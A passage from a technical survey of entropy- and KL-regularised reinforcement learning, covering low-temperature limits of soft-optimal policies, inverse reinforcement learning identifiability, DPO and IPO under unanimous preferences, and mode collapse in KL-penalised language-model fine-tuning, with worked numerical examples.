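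At any positive T, the policy with separate temperatures scores worse on the regularised objective than the soft-optimal policy. Jhaveri and colleagues give no rate of convergence, so a designer cannot tell from their theorem how low the two temperatures must be.

### A reported collapse onto one action

Jhaveri and colleagues compared the two methods in a process with three states and two actions, a uniform reference policy and γ = 0.9. They estimated the values with soft Q-learning, which solves the soft Bellman equation from sampled experience. In one state, where both actions were optimal, the policy with σ = T² approached an even split between them as T fell, while the ordinary soft-optimal policy collapsed onto a single action.

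A complete collapse cannot be the exact limit. At least one of the two actions is best in any state, so a uniform reference policy gives the best actions a probability of at least one half. The soft maximum is therefore at most T log 2 below the exact maximum at each step, and at most T log 2/(1 − γ) below it over all steps. Two equally good actions can then differ in soft value by at most 9T log 2, so the odds between them are at most 512 to 1. The less favoured action has a probability of at least 1 in 513, or about 0.2 per cent. That is hard to distinguish from zero on a plot, so the reported result is consistent with a large but finite preference.

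Rounding can also produce an apparent collapse. In a second experiment, with temperatures as low as 10⁻⁹, Jhaveri and colleagues found that the ordinary method led to different limits in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 1 and 2 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, more than 100 times the lowest temperature. At that temperature, a rounding error of that size in a value is enough to turn an even choice into near certainty.

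### Optimal policies that stay out of reach

An argmax policy that always goes left is optimal in the example above, but no soft-optimal policy with an entropy bonus comes close to it at any temperature. More generally, in a finite problem where the reference policy allows every action, a bound like the one just given keeps the probability of every optimal action above a fixed positive level, so the limit never breaks ties deterministically.

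Regularised learning also cannot select actions to which the reference policy gives zero probability. In an example from Jhaveri and colleagues, an agent is rewarded only for picking exactly one half from the numbers between 0 and 1, and it earns nothing at any temperature because that number has zero reference probability. More generally, they show that as T falls, the values rise towards the best that an agent can achieve without relying on such actions. In a finite problem, this limit equals the true optimum if the reference policy gives every action positive probability.

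In the example with one half, the result changes if the target has any positive width. If one millionth of the interval earns the reward, the agent hits it half the time at T = 0.072. If the target shrinks to one trillionth, the agent needs T = 0.036 to hit it half the time. For any positive width, the agent nearly always hits the target at a low enough temperature, but no temperature achieves this when the width is zero.

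The theorem about values also covers infinite problems, but the policies in those problems need not converge. Suppose the agent has infinitely many options, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The reference policy gives option k probability 2^−k, and option k earns 1 − 1000^−k. As T falls, the agent rules out the low-numbered options one after another and leaves the rest in their reference proportions. The lowest-numbered option left has about half the remaining probability, and that option and every second one after it together have about two thirds. The probability of choosing an odd-numbered option therefore keeps moving between about two thirds, when the lowest option left is odd, and about one third, when it is even. The value of the problem still converges to 1.

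### The price of open options

So far the entropy bonus has only broken ties between equally good moves, but at a positive temperature it can also outweigh a difference in reward. Suppose one move leads to a state with a single action, while another earns 0.1 less but leads to a state with 100 equally good actions. Without discounting, the 100 actions add T log 100 to the value of the second move, so the agent prefers it once T exceeds 0.1/log 100, or about 0.022.

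| T | Takes the worse move: soft-optimal with entropy bonus | Takes the worse move: softmax over optimal values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 40% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.005% |

Softmax over optimal values makes the worse move less likely than the better one at every temperature. The soft-optimal agent reverses this order at a temperature that depends on how many options there are and how long they last. If the agent has the same 100 options at each of ten steps, the reversal occurs at about T = 0.0022. This preference for keeping options open resembles the one in arguments about power-seeking, but it comes from the bonus and is absent in the zero-temperature limit whenever keeping options open reduces reward at all. It is also absent at every temperature if the agent has a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, since choosing evenly among 100 good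 actions matches that policy exactly.

### Walking beside a cliff

Cliff walking is a standard test problem in which the shortest route to a goal runs along the edge of a cliff. *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes* (2019) uses a version on a 6 by 4 grid, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 100 for entering the bottom row, which is the cliff.

A smaller version shows how the two kinds of softmax agent differ. The edge route takes five steps, and at each one the walker can go forward or step off the cliff, which carries a penalty of 100 and ends the walk. The inland route takes seven steps, and at each one the walker has two actions, both of which lead forward. Every step forward carries a penalty of 1, and there is no discounting.

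| T | Takes the edge: soft-optimal with entropy bonus | Takes the edge: softmax over optimal values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96% | 99.97% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 98% |
| 1 | 5% | 88% |
| 4 | 1% | 62% |
| 20 | 1% | 52% |

Softmax over optimal values uses values of −5 for the edge route and −7 for the inland route, which assume that the walker never slips. At T = 20, a walker who takes the edge falls about 4 per cent of the time and averages about −8.7, which is worse than the inland route. The walker still chooses the edge slightly more than half the time.

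The soft-optimal agent switches to the inland route at about T = 0.41. It avoids the edge because it has to act almost deterministically there, while the inland route lets it collect an entropy bonus at all seven steps. Caution about falling doesn't explain the switch, since the chance of stepping off the edge at that temperature is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ per step. With a KL penalty and a uniform reference policy, the switch happens at a higher temperature, about T = 0.58, because the agent no longer earns a bonus for the longer route's extra steps.

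On the grid, an agent with four safe moves can earn an entropy bonus of up to T log 4 per step. When T is somewhat above 0.72, this bonus outweighs the step penalty, and without discounting the agent does best by wandering and never reaching the goal.

*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) finds the corresponding pattern in a cliff-walking problem. A policy that maximises only entropy keeps well away from the edge, while one that maximises both reward and entropy, at T = 4, stays closer. In two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and hopping on one leg, policies trained at higher temperatures were more cautious, earning less reward but generally withstanding larger disturbances. The researchers measured this using each policy's mode, its most likely action. Removing the randomness after training therefore does not make the agent an exact maximiser, because the values it learned still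 depend on the training temperature.

### Control tasks that need precision

In the cliff example, the agent's preference for randomness leads it to take a two-step detour. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that the loss can be much larger when success requires precise actions. In their simplest example, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. In the good state the agent picks again, earning 1 if the number is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. In the bad state it earns −1 whatever it picks.

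An exact maximiser goes to the good state and earns 1. But at T = 1 and γ = 0.99, the first move towards the good state has a soft value of −0.603, compared with −0.304 for the move towards the bad state. This is because the soft maximum here integrates exp(Q/T) over an interval of actions, and only a tenth of that interval is useful in the good state. The soft values favour the good state only when T is below 2/log 10, or about 0.87.

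At T = 1 the exact soft-optimal policy goes to the bad state 57 per cent of the time. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues tested, went there almost always. It represents the policy as a single bell-shaped distribution, which settled in the middle of the wrong half. Much of the failure in this example therefore comes from the restricted form of the policy, in addition to the effect of temperature.

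Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for any decision process with continuous actions, any positive temperature and any chosen state, the process can be modified so that the soft-optimal policy in that state is any policy, including the worst possible one, without changing the policy of an exact maximiser. They insert new states between the chosen state and its successors. In each new state, one interval of actions leads to the original successor and another ends the process with a fixed reward. By adjusting the interval lengths and final rewards, they can give each new state any soft value.

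Zhang and colleagues prove that, however low the temperature T is, some process exists in which the soft-optimal policy is as bad as possible, so no temperature is safe for every process. This is consistent with convergence as T goes to zero, because they fix the temperature first and then build the process.

To see whether this happens in practice, they compared soft actor-critic at T = 0.2 with proximal policy optimisation, which they ran without an entropy bonus. Soft actor-critic did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, but better at swinging up a two-link arm, getting round a wall and hopping. The algorithms differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone does not show that entropy caused the failures.

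Zhang and colleagues also trained a second set of value estimates on the same experience, without the entropy term. In a state where the vehicle was about to leave its path, the soft values, which include that term, were higher for an action that took it further off, while the plain values were higher for steering back. The researchers then changed soft actor-critic to use the plain values wherever the two sets differed greatly, which mostly corrected its behaviour with the vehicle and the quadrotor. Automatically tuning a single temperature for the whole task helped in some of the difficult tasks but not all, and never outperformed the method without entropy.

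In the tasks where soft actor-critic did better, the entropy bonus helped the agent explore. For example, the method without entropy got stuck in front of the wall because every small change to its policy looked worse. Entropy can help an agent find a good policy even if it makes the final policy suboptimal.

### How much reward regularisation costs

The inequality that determines the limit also bounds the reward lost at each temperature. In Müller and Cayci's version, the loss is at most T times the smallest divergence of any optimal policy from the reference policy. With n actions in every state and a uniform reference policy, this is at most T log n per step, or T log n/(1 − γ) in total. *DICE* (2026) derives the same bound for a single softmax choice.

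At low T, this bound is often much larger than the actual loss. In the example with 100 options, the actual loss at T = 0.01 is about 0.00045, while the largest possible entropy gives a bound of T log 101, or 0.046. Müller and Cayci prove that in finite problems the loss eventually falls exponentially, in proportion to exp(−Δ/T) apart from powers of 1/T. Here Δ is the smallest amount by which any suboptimal action falls short of the best one in its state, measured in total discounted reward. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no better exponential rate is possible.

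The powers of 1/T in the upper bound can offset its exponential decay until T is very small. Suppose each state has two actions, one better than the other by at least 0.1, with rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9. The factor in the bound is then about (1/T)^6.9, and the exponential estimate improves on the linear one only below about T = 0.002. The true loss may become small at much higher temperatures, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

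*Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) notes that small error probabilities can also add up to a noticeable loss when there are many actions.

### Zero-sum games and the same principle

The rule that the limit has the highest entropy among the optimal policies carries over to one class of games. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) writes the logit equilibrium of such a game as the solution of a single problem, in which one player maximises and the other minimises

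payoff + T H(μ) − T H(ν),

where μ and ν are the players' mixed strategies and the payoff is the maximiser's. The solution is unique at every positive T.

Let (μ, ν) be this logit equilibrium and (μ*, ν*) any Nash equilibrium. Neither player can gain in the regularised game by switching to a Nash strategy, so the objective at (μ*, ν) is at most the objective at (μ, ν*). In the original game, μ* guarantees the maximiser at least the value of the game, and ν* holds the maximiser to at most that value. The payoff at (μ*, ν) is therefore at least as high as at (μ, ν*), and the entropies have to make up the difference:

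H(μ) + H(ν) ≥ H(μ*) + H(ν*).

As T goes to zero, the logit equilibrium must approach the Nash equilibrium with the highest total entropy. In a zero-sum game, any optimal strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy of the other, so each player ends up with the most random of their own optimal strategies. For example, if one player in matching pennies has two identical copies of heads, in the limit that player plays each copy a quarter of the time and tails half the time. The copies don't change the overall probability of heads here, but they could change which equilibrium is selected in a coordination game.

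This uniqueness makes the logit equilibrium useful for computation. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) uses it to approximate a Nash equilibrium. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) extends the approach to zero-sum games with several states. The regularised equilibrium of these games is also unique at every positive temperature, and its distance from the equilibrium of the original game is bounded by a quantity that depends on T.

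With several states, however, the selection rule changes, because each player's moves affect how much the other can randomise without losing value. The opponent's entropy lowers the maximiser's regularised payoff, so a maximiser who is otherwise indifferent between two moves favours the one that leaves the opponent fewer good replies. If one move leaves one good reply and the other leaves two equally good ones, the maximiser favours the first by odds of 2^γ to 1.

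In general games the argument fails at the step that compares payoffs, because one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. No single objective describes both players, and a Nash strategy guarantees no particular payoff when the opponent plays something else. *DICE*, like McKelvey and Palfrey's theorem, shows only that every limit is an equilibrium of the original game and gives no rule for which one. The earlier examples show that entropy does not determine which one either. Ann and Bob's coordination game has a mixed equilibrium with more entropy than either strict one, yet the path from uniform play ends at a strict equilibrium. In the punishment game with a fine of 4, the path ends at defection without punishment, which has zero entropy, although cooperation with an even chance of punishment is also approachable.

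## Inferring goals from choices: what perfect rationality hides

The cases so far derived an agent's behaviour from the given values of its options. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses. An engineer who wants a robot to imitate a skilled driver can use any reward function that produces good driving, but a researcher who wants to know what a person values needs the right one.

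An observer inferring goals from choices needs a model of how rewards lead to behaviour, and usually assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses by softmax over the values of its options. Suppose a person chooses A 73 per cent of the time and B 27 per cent of the time, which is odds of 2.7 to 1. Softmax odds are exp(gap/T), where the gap is the difference in value and T is the temperature, so A is worth about T more than B. If A were worth 2T more, the person would choose it 88 per cent of the time. An exact maximiser chooses A every time, whether the gap is 0.01 or 1,000, so the observer learns only which option is better.

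At any positive temperature T, however low, the utility gap between two options equals T times the log of the odds of choosing the better one, so exact choice probabilities determine the size of the gap. The limit is singular because at T = 0 the odds are infinite, the formula is undefined, and the probabilities no longer determine the gap's size.

An exact maximiser's choices generally reveal only a ranking of the options, but if the observer can offer gambles, they can also reveal the relative sizes of the gaps in value between options. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C. Then B's value lies 70 per cent of the way from C's to A's. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows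 that preferences over all such gambles between courses of action reveal as much as noisy comparisons do, apart from the overall scale.

### What a policy reveals about rewards

In a sequential problem, an agent may take an action for its immediate reward or for what comes later. Suppose someone usually walks through a park to a café instead of along a street to a bank. One reward function gives 1 for walking through the park and nothing for the café. Another gives nothing for the park and 1/γ for reaching the café one step later, which is worth 1 after discounting by γ. Both lead to the same choice probabilities at every temperature.

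The second reward function comes from the first by potential shaping. This method assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The added terms cancel along any path, except for a constant that depends only on the starting state, so no choice changes. In the example, Φ is −1/γ at the café and zero elsewhere.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this is the only ambiguity for a soft-optimal agent with an entropy bonus, if rewards depend only on the state and action and the observer knows T. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives every reward function that leads to the policy π:

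r(s, a) = T log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)],

where V can be any function of the state. In a problem with 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 40 rewards to find. The policy supplies 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The other 10 are the values V(s), which the policy leaves completely open.

Skalse and colleagues prove that softmax choice over optimal values leaves the same ambiguity. When they let rewards depend on which state comes next, behaviour reveals only the average reward over next states. If a bus is late half the time, we cannot tell from someone's choices whether they get a reward of 1 when it is on time or 1 when it is late.

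An optimal policy, by contrast, gives the observer inequalities instead of equations. If each of the 10 states has a single best action, the observer learns 30 facts of the form "this action is worth less than that one". A small enough change to any of the 40 rewards leaves them all true. Skalse and colleagues show that one can assign any values to the states and make the inferior actions worse by any amount, as long as the same actions remain best. If the observer assumes only that the agent's actions are among the best, even a constant reward fits, since it makes every action optimal. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) dealt with this by choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. That rules out a constant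 reward, but the method, not the agent, determines the size of the margin.

These ambiguities do no harm if the observer only wants an optimal policy for the same environment, because all the candidate goals lead to the same policy. They matter when the environment changes, for example if the café and the bank swap places. Someone who likes the park would keep walking through it, while someone who wants the café would switch to the street.

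Seeing the person choose both before and after the swap would settle the question. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that the policies of soft-optimal agents in two sufficiently different environments determine their shared reward function up to a constant. Two different discount factors can also be enough. For example, a less patient person with the same tastes would be just as drawn to the park but less drawn to the café.

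### Why scale and temperature cannot be separated

Since only the ratio of rewards to T affects softmax choices, a person who chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time may have a reward gap of 1 and a temperature of 1, or a gap of 10 and a temperature of 10. More data does not help distinguish these cases. Laboratory economists can estimate T because they set the payoffs themselves. An observer who has to infer the rewards needs another way to fix their scale, such as the person's choices between known sums of money, and has to assume that the person is equally noisy in both tasks.

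Assuming the wrong temperature is sometimes harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the error only rescales the inferred reward, provided that the learner allows rewards of the necessary size. Rescaling does not change which policies are optimal.

The temperature matters more when the observer has fixed the scale of the rewards in advance. Suppose a person with T = 1 chooses between two options whose rewards differ by 1, and an observer knows the difference but considers each option equally likely to be the better one. If the observer correctly assumes T = 1, a single choice of A makes the odds that A is better 2.7 to 1. Assuming T = 0.1 makes the odds 22,000 to 1, but the person picks the worse option 27 per cent of the time, so the observer will often be almost certain of something false. Assuming T = 10 gives odds of only 1.1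 to 1, and the observer merely needs more data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) similarly reports that overestimating a person's precision is particularly harmful, and that estimating it from the data helps to avoid this.

### How many choices it takes

In theory, an observer can infer the size of every gap in value between options from the choices of a softmax agent at any positive temperature, but the observer has to wait for mistakes. The agent picks the worse of two options on average once in every 1 + exp(gap/T) choices.

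| Gap divided by T | Choices until the worse option first appears (average) | Choices needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 510 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 950 |
| 5 | 149 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.2 million |
| 20 | 490 million | 49 billion |

Until the agent makes its first mistake, the observer can only put a lower limit on the gap. After 1,000 choices of A and none of B, the observer can rule out a gap below 5.8T with 95 per cent confidence, but gaps of 10T and 1,000T fit the data almost equally well. An observer with limited data therefore cannot distinguish a sufficiently cold softmax agent from an exact maximiser. In a sequential problem, the observer needs this many visits to each state, and the agent may reach some states only by mistake.

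Too much noise also makes gaps hard to measure. Estimating a gap with a standard error of 10 per cent of its size takes about 40,000 choices when the gap is 0.1T, compared with about 230 when it is 2.4T, the size that requires the fewest choices.

### When the model of the person is wrong

People are not exactly Boltzmann-rational, but the model may fit their choices well anyway. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward function, which need not be the agent's own. Haile and colleagues found a similar problem in games, where a free choice of noise, rather than of rewards, can explain any behaviour.

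Skalse and Abate work out which wrong assumptions about how a person chooses are harmless when data is unlimited. Suppose an observer assumes softmax choice over optimal values, and the person takes every action at least sometimes. The observer is guaranteed to find a reward function with the right optimal policies only if the person takes the best actions most often. If the observer wants to rank all policies correctly, the only harmless error is a wrong temperature. An observer who assumes exact optimality has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way.

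Soft-optimal agents can violate the condition that the best action is the most common. In the earlier example with 100 open options, an agent with an entropy bonus took the worse move 97 per cent of the time at T = 0.1. An observer who assumes softmax over optimal values at the same temperature would conclude that this move is better by 0.36, when it is worse by 0.1.

A wrong discount factor or incorrect transition probabilities can lead to the wrong optimal policies under all three models. For instance, the additions in potential shaping cancel only for the discount factor used to compute them. However, the theorem requires the optimal policies to match exactly, and Skalse and Abate expect small errors in these assumptions to have small effects. Their sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), replaces the exact-match requirement with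 conditions for keeping the error below a chosen threshold.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also measure the size of the error. They first prove that when actions are continuous, a tiny error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction changes the person's action probabilities only in minute intervals around the actions in the data, so the observed actions imply a different reward even though the person's overall behaviour hardly changes.

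Real people are unlikely to deviate in such a targeted way. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition on how smoothly choice probabilities vary with the reward. Their construction violates this condition. When the condition holds, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average KL divergence between the person's actual policy and the assumed one.

They tested this in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, and others cared too little about later rewards. The researchers also trained a policy to imitate 10 human players, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. But each experiment had only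 one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, and the theory assumes that unlimited data would identify the reward. The ambiguities described above therefore do not affect these results.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports a larger loss. An observer who always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with a precision of 10 inferred rewards much worse than one who used the correct model, and this loss was larger than the differences between the kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The observer concludes that the two rewards are about equally good.

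People may also be learning while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a fixed temperature describes a persistent failure to optimise, not learning. The paper models a learner who makes softmax choices using reward estimates that gradually approach the true rewards.

#### Similar options

As in coordination games, adding near copies of one option takes softmax probability away from the others. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people behave this way by asking 80 online participants to choose a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. A second group saw the same left route and three similar, equally short routes on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23 per cent of the second group would go left, but 41 per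 cent of the 37 people in that group did. The paper's own model, which gives less weight to options that resemble many others, predicts 47.5 per cent, which was not significantly different from the data.

Changing the temperature would not fix the Boltzmann prediction, because four equally good routes each get a quarter of the choices at any T. The error also affects inference. The observer learns too little from a demonstrated route with many near copies, because its predicted probability is low even for someone who likes it, and too much from a route with few.

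Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm that was carrying a mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. To interpret a movement, the researchers had to compare it with a random sample of other possible movements. In the laptop task, with a small sample and a single demonstration, their model's conclusions depended less on the sample than the Boltzmann model's did. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so the experiment does not show which model was more accurate.

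### Unanimous preferences

Developers of language models often infer rewards from comparisons, in which a person sees two responses and picks the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person prefers y to y′ with probability

1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))),

which is softmax choice at T = 1. Fixing the temperature in this way measures rewards in units of the labellers' noise. If labellers prefer y 73 per cent of the time, the fitted gap is 1, and a policy trained with a KL penalty at T = 0.5 multiplies the reference policy's odds by 7.4. If more careful labellers with the same tastes prefer y 88 per cent of the time, the gap is 2 and the factor is 55. The same penalty therefore allows the policy to move further when the labels are less noisy.

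If everyone prefers y to y′, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, because no finite gap gives a probability of 1. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal policy then never produces y′, whatever the temperature and however much the reference policy favours it, so the KL penalty has no effect.

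Small samples make this common. With one label per pair, every pair is unanimous. If people prefer y 80 per cent of the time, five independent labels will all favour y about a third of the time. Five unanimous labels are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true preference rate as low as 55 per cent.

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy on it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this offers some protection, because developers regularise the reward model and the gaps between its rewards stay finite. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the relation between a reward function and its soft-optimal policy to fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Without a separate reward model, it loses this protection, although stopping training early can limit the damage.

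Their proposed repair, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability of being preferred as the reward, which cannot exceed 1. In practice it trains the policy so that, for each labelled pair,

log(π(y)/π(y′)) − log(π₀(y)/π₀(y′))

is close to 1/(2T), where y is the preferred response and π₀ the reference policy. With two responses, a unanimous preference and a uniform reference policy, IPO chooses the preferred response 51 per cent of the time at T = 10, 62 per cent at T = 1 and 99 per cent at T = 0.1. DPO chooses it every time at all three temperatures.

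Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in a test of the mathematics that didn't involve language models. They trained policies over three actions, with one comparison for each pair. When one action won both of its comparisons, DPO converged to always choosing it at every temperature they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy at higher temperatures.

A drawback of the bounded target is that IPO may leave the worse response more likely if the reference policy favours it strongly enough, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. At T = 0.1 the target is 5, so IPO can reverse odds of up to about 148 to 1. If the reference policy favours the worse of two 200-word responses by 0.1 in log-probability per word, the odds are e²⁰, or about 490 million to 1. A KL penalty is meant to provide some resistance to these reversals,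 but in IPO the strength of that resistance does not depend on how much better the preferred response is.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) repeats the point that DPO's unbounded rewards can overwhelm the penalty, and bases one of its training methods on IPO. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that DPO uses the direction of each preference but not its strength. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying the assumed precision from one comparison to the next, so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less.

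*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) criticizes both standard methods for treating the fitted reward as exact. When two responses have nearly equal fitted rewards but one estimate is much less certain, it recommends choosing the response with the more certain estimate. By the same reasoning, five unanimous labels support a preference for y but are very weak evidence that the gap is large.

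## Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty

DPO and IPO fit a policy directly to people's comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes answers to a prompt, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The objective usually includes a KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without one, the model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

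A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The only randomness is in its own choices, and the reward depends only on the finished answer. The expected penalties on the individual tokens therefore add up to the KL divergence between two distributions over whole answers, so each answer y to a prompt x can count as a single action. The soft-optimal policy then has the same form as before, with the reward r as the value of an answer:

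π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/T) / Z(x).

As T goes to zero, this becomes the reference policy restricted to the highest-reward answers.

### When a rare answer overtakes a common one

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. Their reference probabilities are 0.7, 0.2999 and 0.0001, and their rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

| T | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 0.02% |
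| 0.1 | 69.0% | 29.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.07 | 62.1% | 26.6% | 11.2% |
| 0.06 | 49.4% | 21.2% | 29.4% |
| 0.05 | 21.9% | 9.4% | 68.8% |
| 0.04 | 2.5% | 1.1% | 96.4% |
| 0.03 | 0.04% | 0.02% | 99.9% |

A and B have the same reward, so the odds of A against B are about 7 to 3 at every temperature. The odds of C against A are exp(0.5/T)/7000, so C becomes more likely than A only when T is below 0.5/log 7000, or about 0.056.

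In general, an answer y₂ with a higher reward but a lower reference probability than y₁ overtakes it at

T = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π₀(y₁) − log π₀(y₂)).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) checked this formula in a small simulation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. One group of good answers had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log reference probability of −5.95, so the formula gives a crossover at T = 0.132. The trained policy preferred the lower-reward group at T = 0.15 and the higher-reward group at T = 0.10.

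The change looks abrupt because the log odds of C against A, 0.5/T − log 7000, are linear in 1/T, not in T. Halving T from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.5 to the log odds, while halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 adds 5. The change is sharper when the better answer has a lower reference probability. If C were a long answer whose log reference probability was 100 below A's, the crossover would be at T = 0.005. Ignoring B, the probability of C would rise from 10 to 90 per cent as T fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049.

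Many developers set T to 0.001. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a reward difference of 0.1 then changes the odds by a factor of about 10⁴³. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the optimal policy would almost always be correct, even on a prompt where the reference policy is correct once in 10⁴³⁰ attempts. This optimum is practically the zero-temperature limit, so any remaining errors on the training prompts must come from the training process.

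KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction matters here. The usual penalty averages over the trained policy's answers. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some training code may have penalised the opposite divergence by accident, which averages over the reference policy's answers. The optimal policy is then

π(y) = T π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The limit in the example is the same, but C overtakes A at about T = 0.29. At low T, the combined probability of A and B falls in proportion to T instead of exponentially.

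### Equally good answers

Lowering T cannot make B more common relative to A. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective itself causes fine-tuned models to lose diversity. One answer gets nearly all the probability if rewards differ and T is low, and rare answers stay rare if rewards are equal.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that the policy cannot collapse because every answer keeps a positive probability. This is true only in a very weak sense, since at T = 0.02, A and B together have a probability of about one in seven million.

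GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to produce 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. They used a range of temperatures and random seeds. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model favoured.

The objective does not fully explain this result. Its only optimum keeps the original odds of 1 versus 2, so runs that settled on different numbers cannot all have reached it. Training must have made the policy more concentrated than the objective requires.

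Ordinary policy gradient training can do this. It raises an answer's score inside the softmax at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, so the more common of two equally good answers rises faster. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the rate for a model with separate parameters for each prompt. Without a penalty, the log odds between two correct answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂ grow in proportion to

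(p₁ − p₂)(1 − V),

where V is the total probability of a correct answer.

Suppose two correct answers start at 20 and 10 per cent, and a single wrong answer has the remaining 70 per cent. The odds between the correct answers start at 2 to 1. With exact gradients and a separate score for each answer, they reach 5 to 1 when the model is correct 90 per cent of the time, 14 to 1 at 99 per cent and 43 to 1 at 99.9 per cent, and they grow without limit. The KL-penalised optimum would keep them at 2 to 1, as would the natural policy gradient, which changes each score by the advantage alone.

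GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards to restore diversity. Their method picks the most common answer z among those above a quality threshold, and gives every other answer y above the threshold a reward of

r(z) + T log(π₀(z)/π₀(y)).

If A, B and C all pass the threshold, each has probability one third at every temperature T. The bonus for rarity shrinks only as fast as T, so it still affects the limit.

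With this change, many runs of the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The researchers also trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on creative questions. Its average score from a separate reward model was 1.45 with the change, 1.28 with the ordinary version of the same algorithm, and 1.60 when they penalised the opposite KL divergence. The evidence on diversity was weaker. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.9 with the ordinary version, 4.1 with the change and 4.6 with the opposite divergence, with standard errors of about 0.25, and a measure based on meaning did not improve.

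*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising expected reward, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes the resulting pressure and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, so that the policy comes to choose answers in proportion to their rewards. In the example, it would choose A and B 25 per cent of the time each, and C 50 per cent of the time.

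### Answers that training never samples

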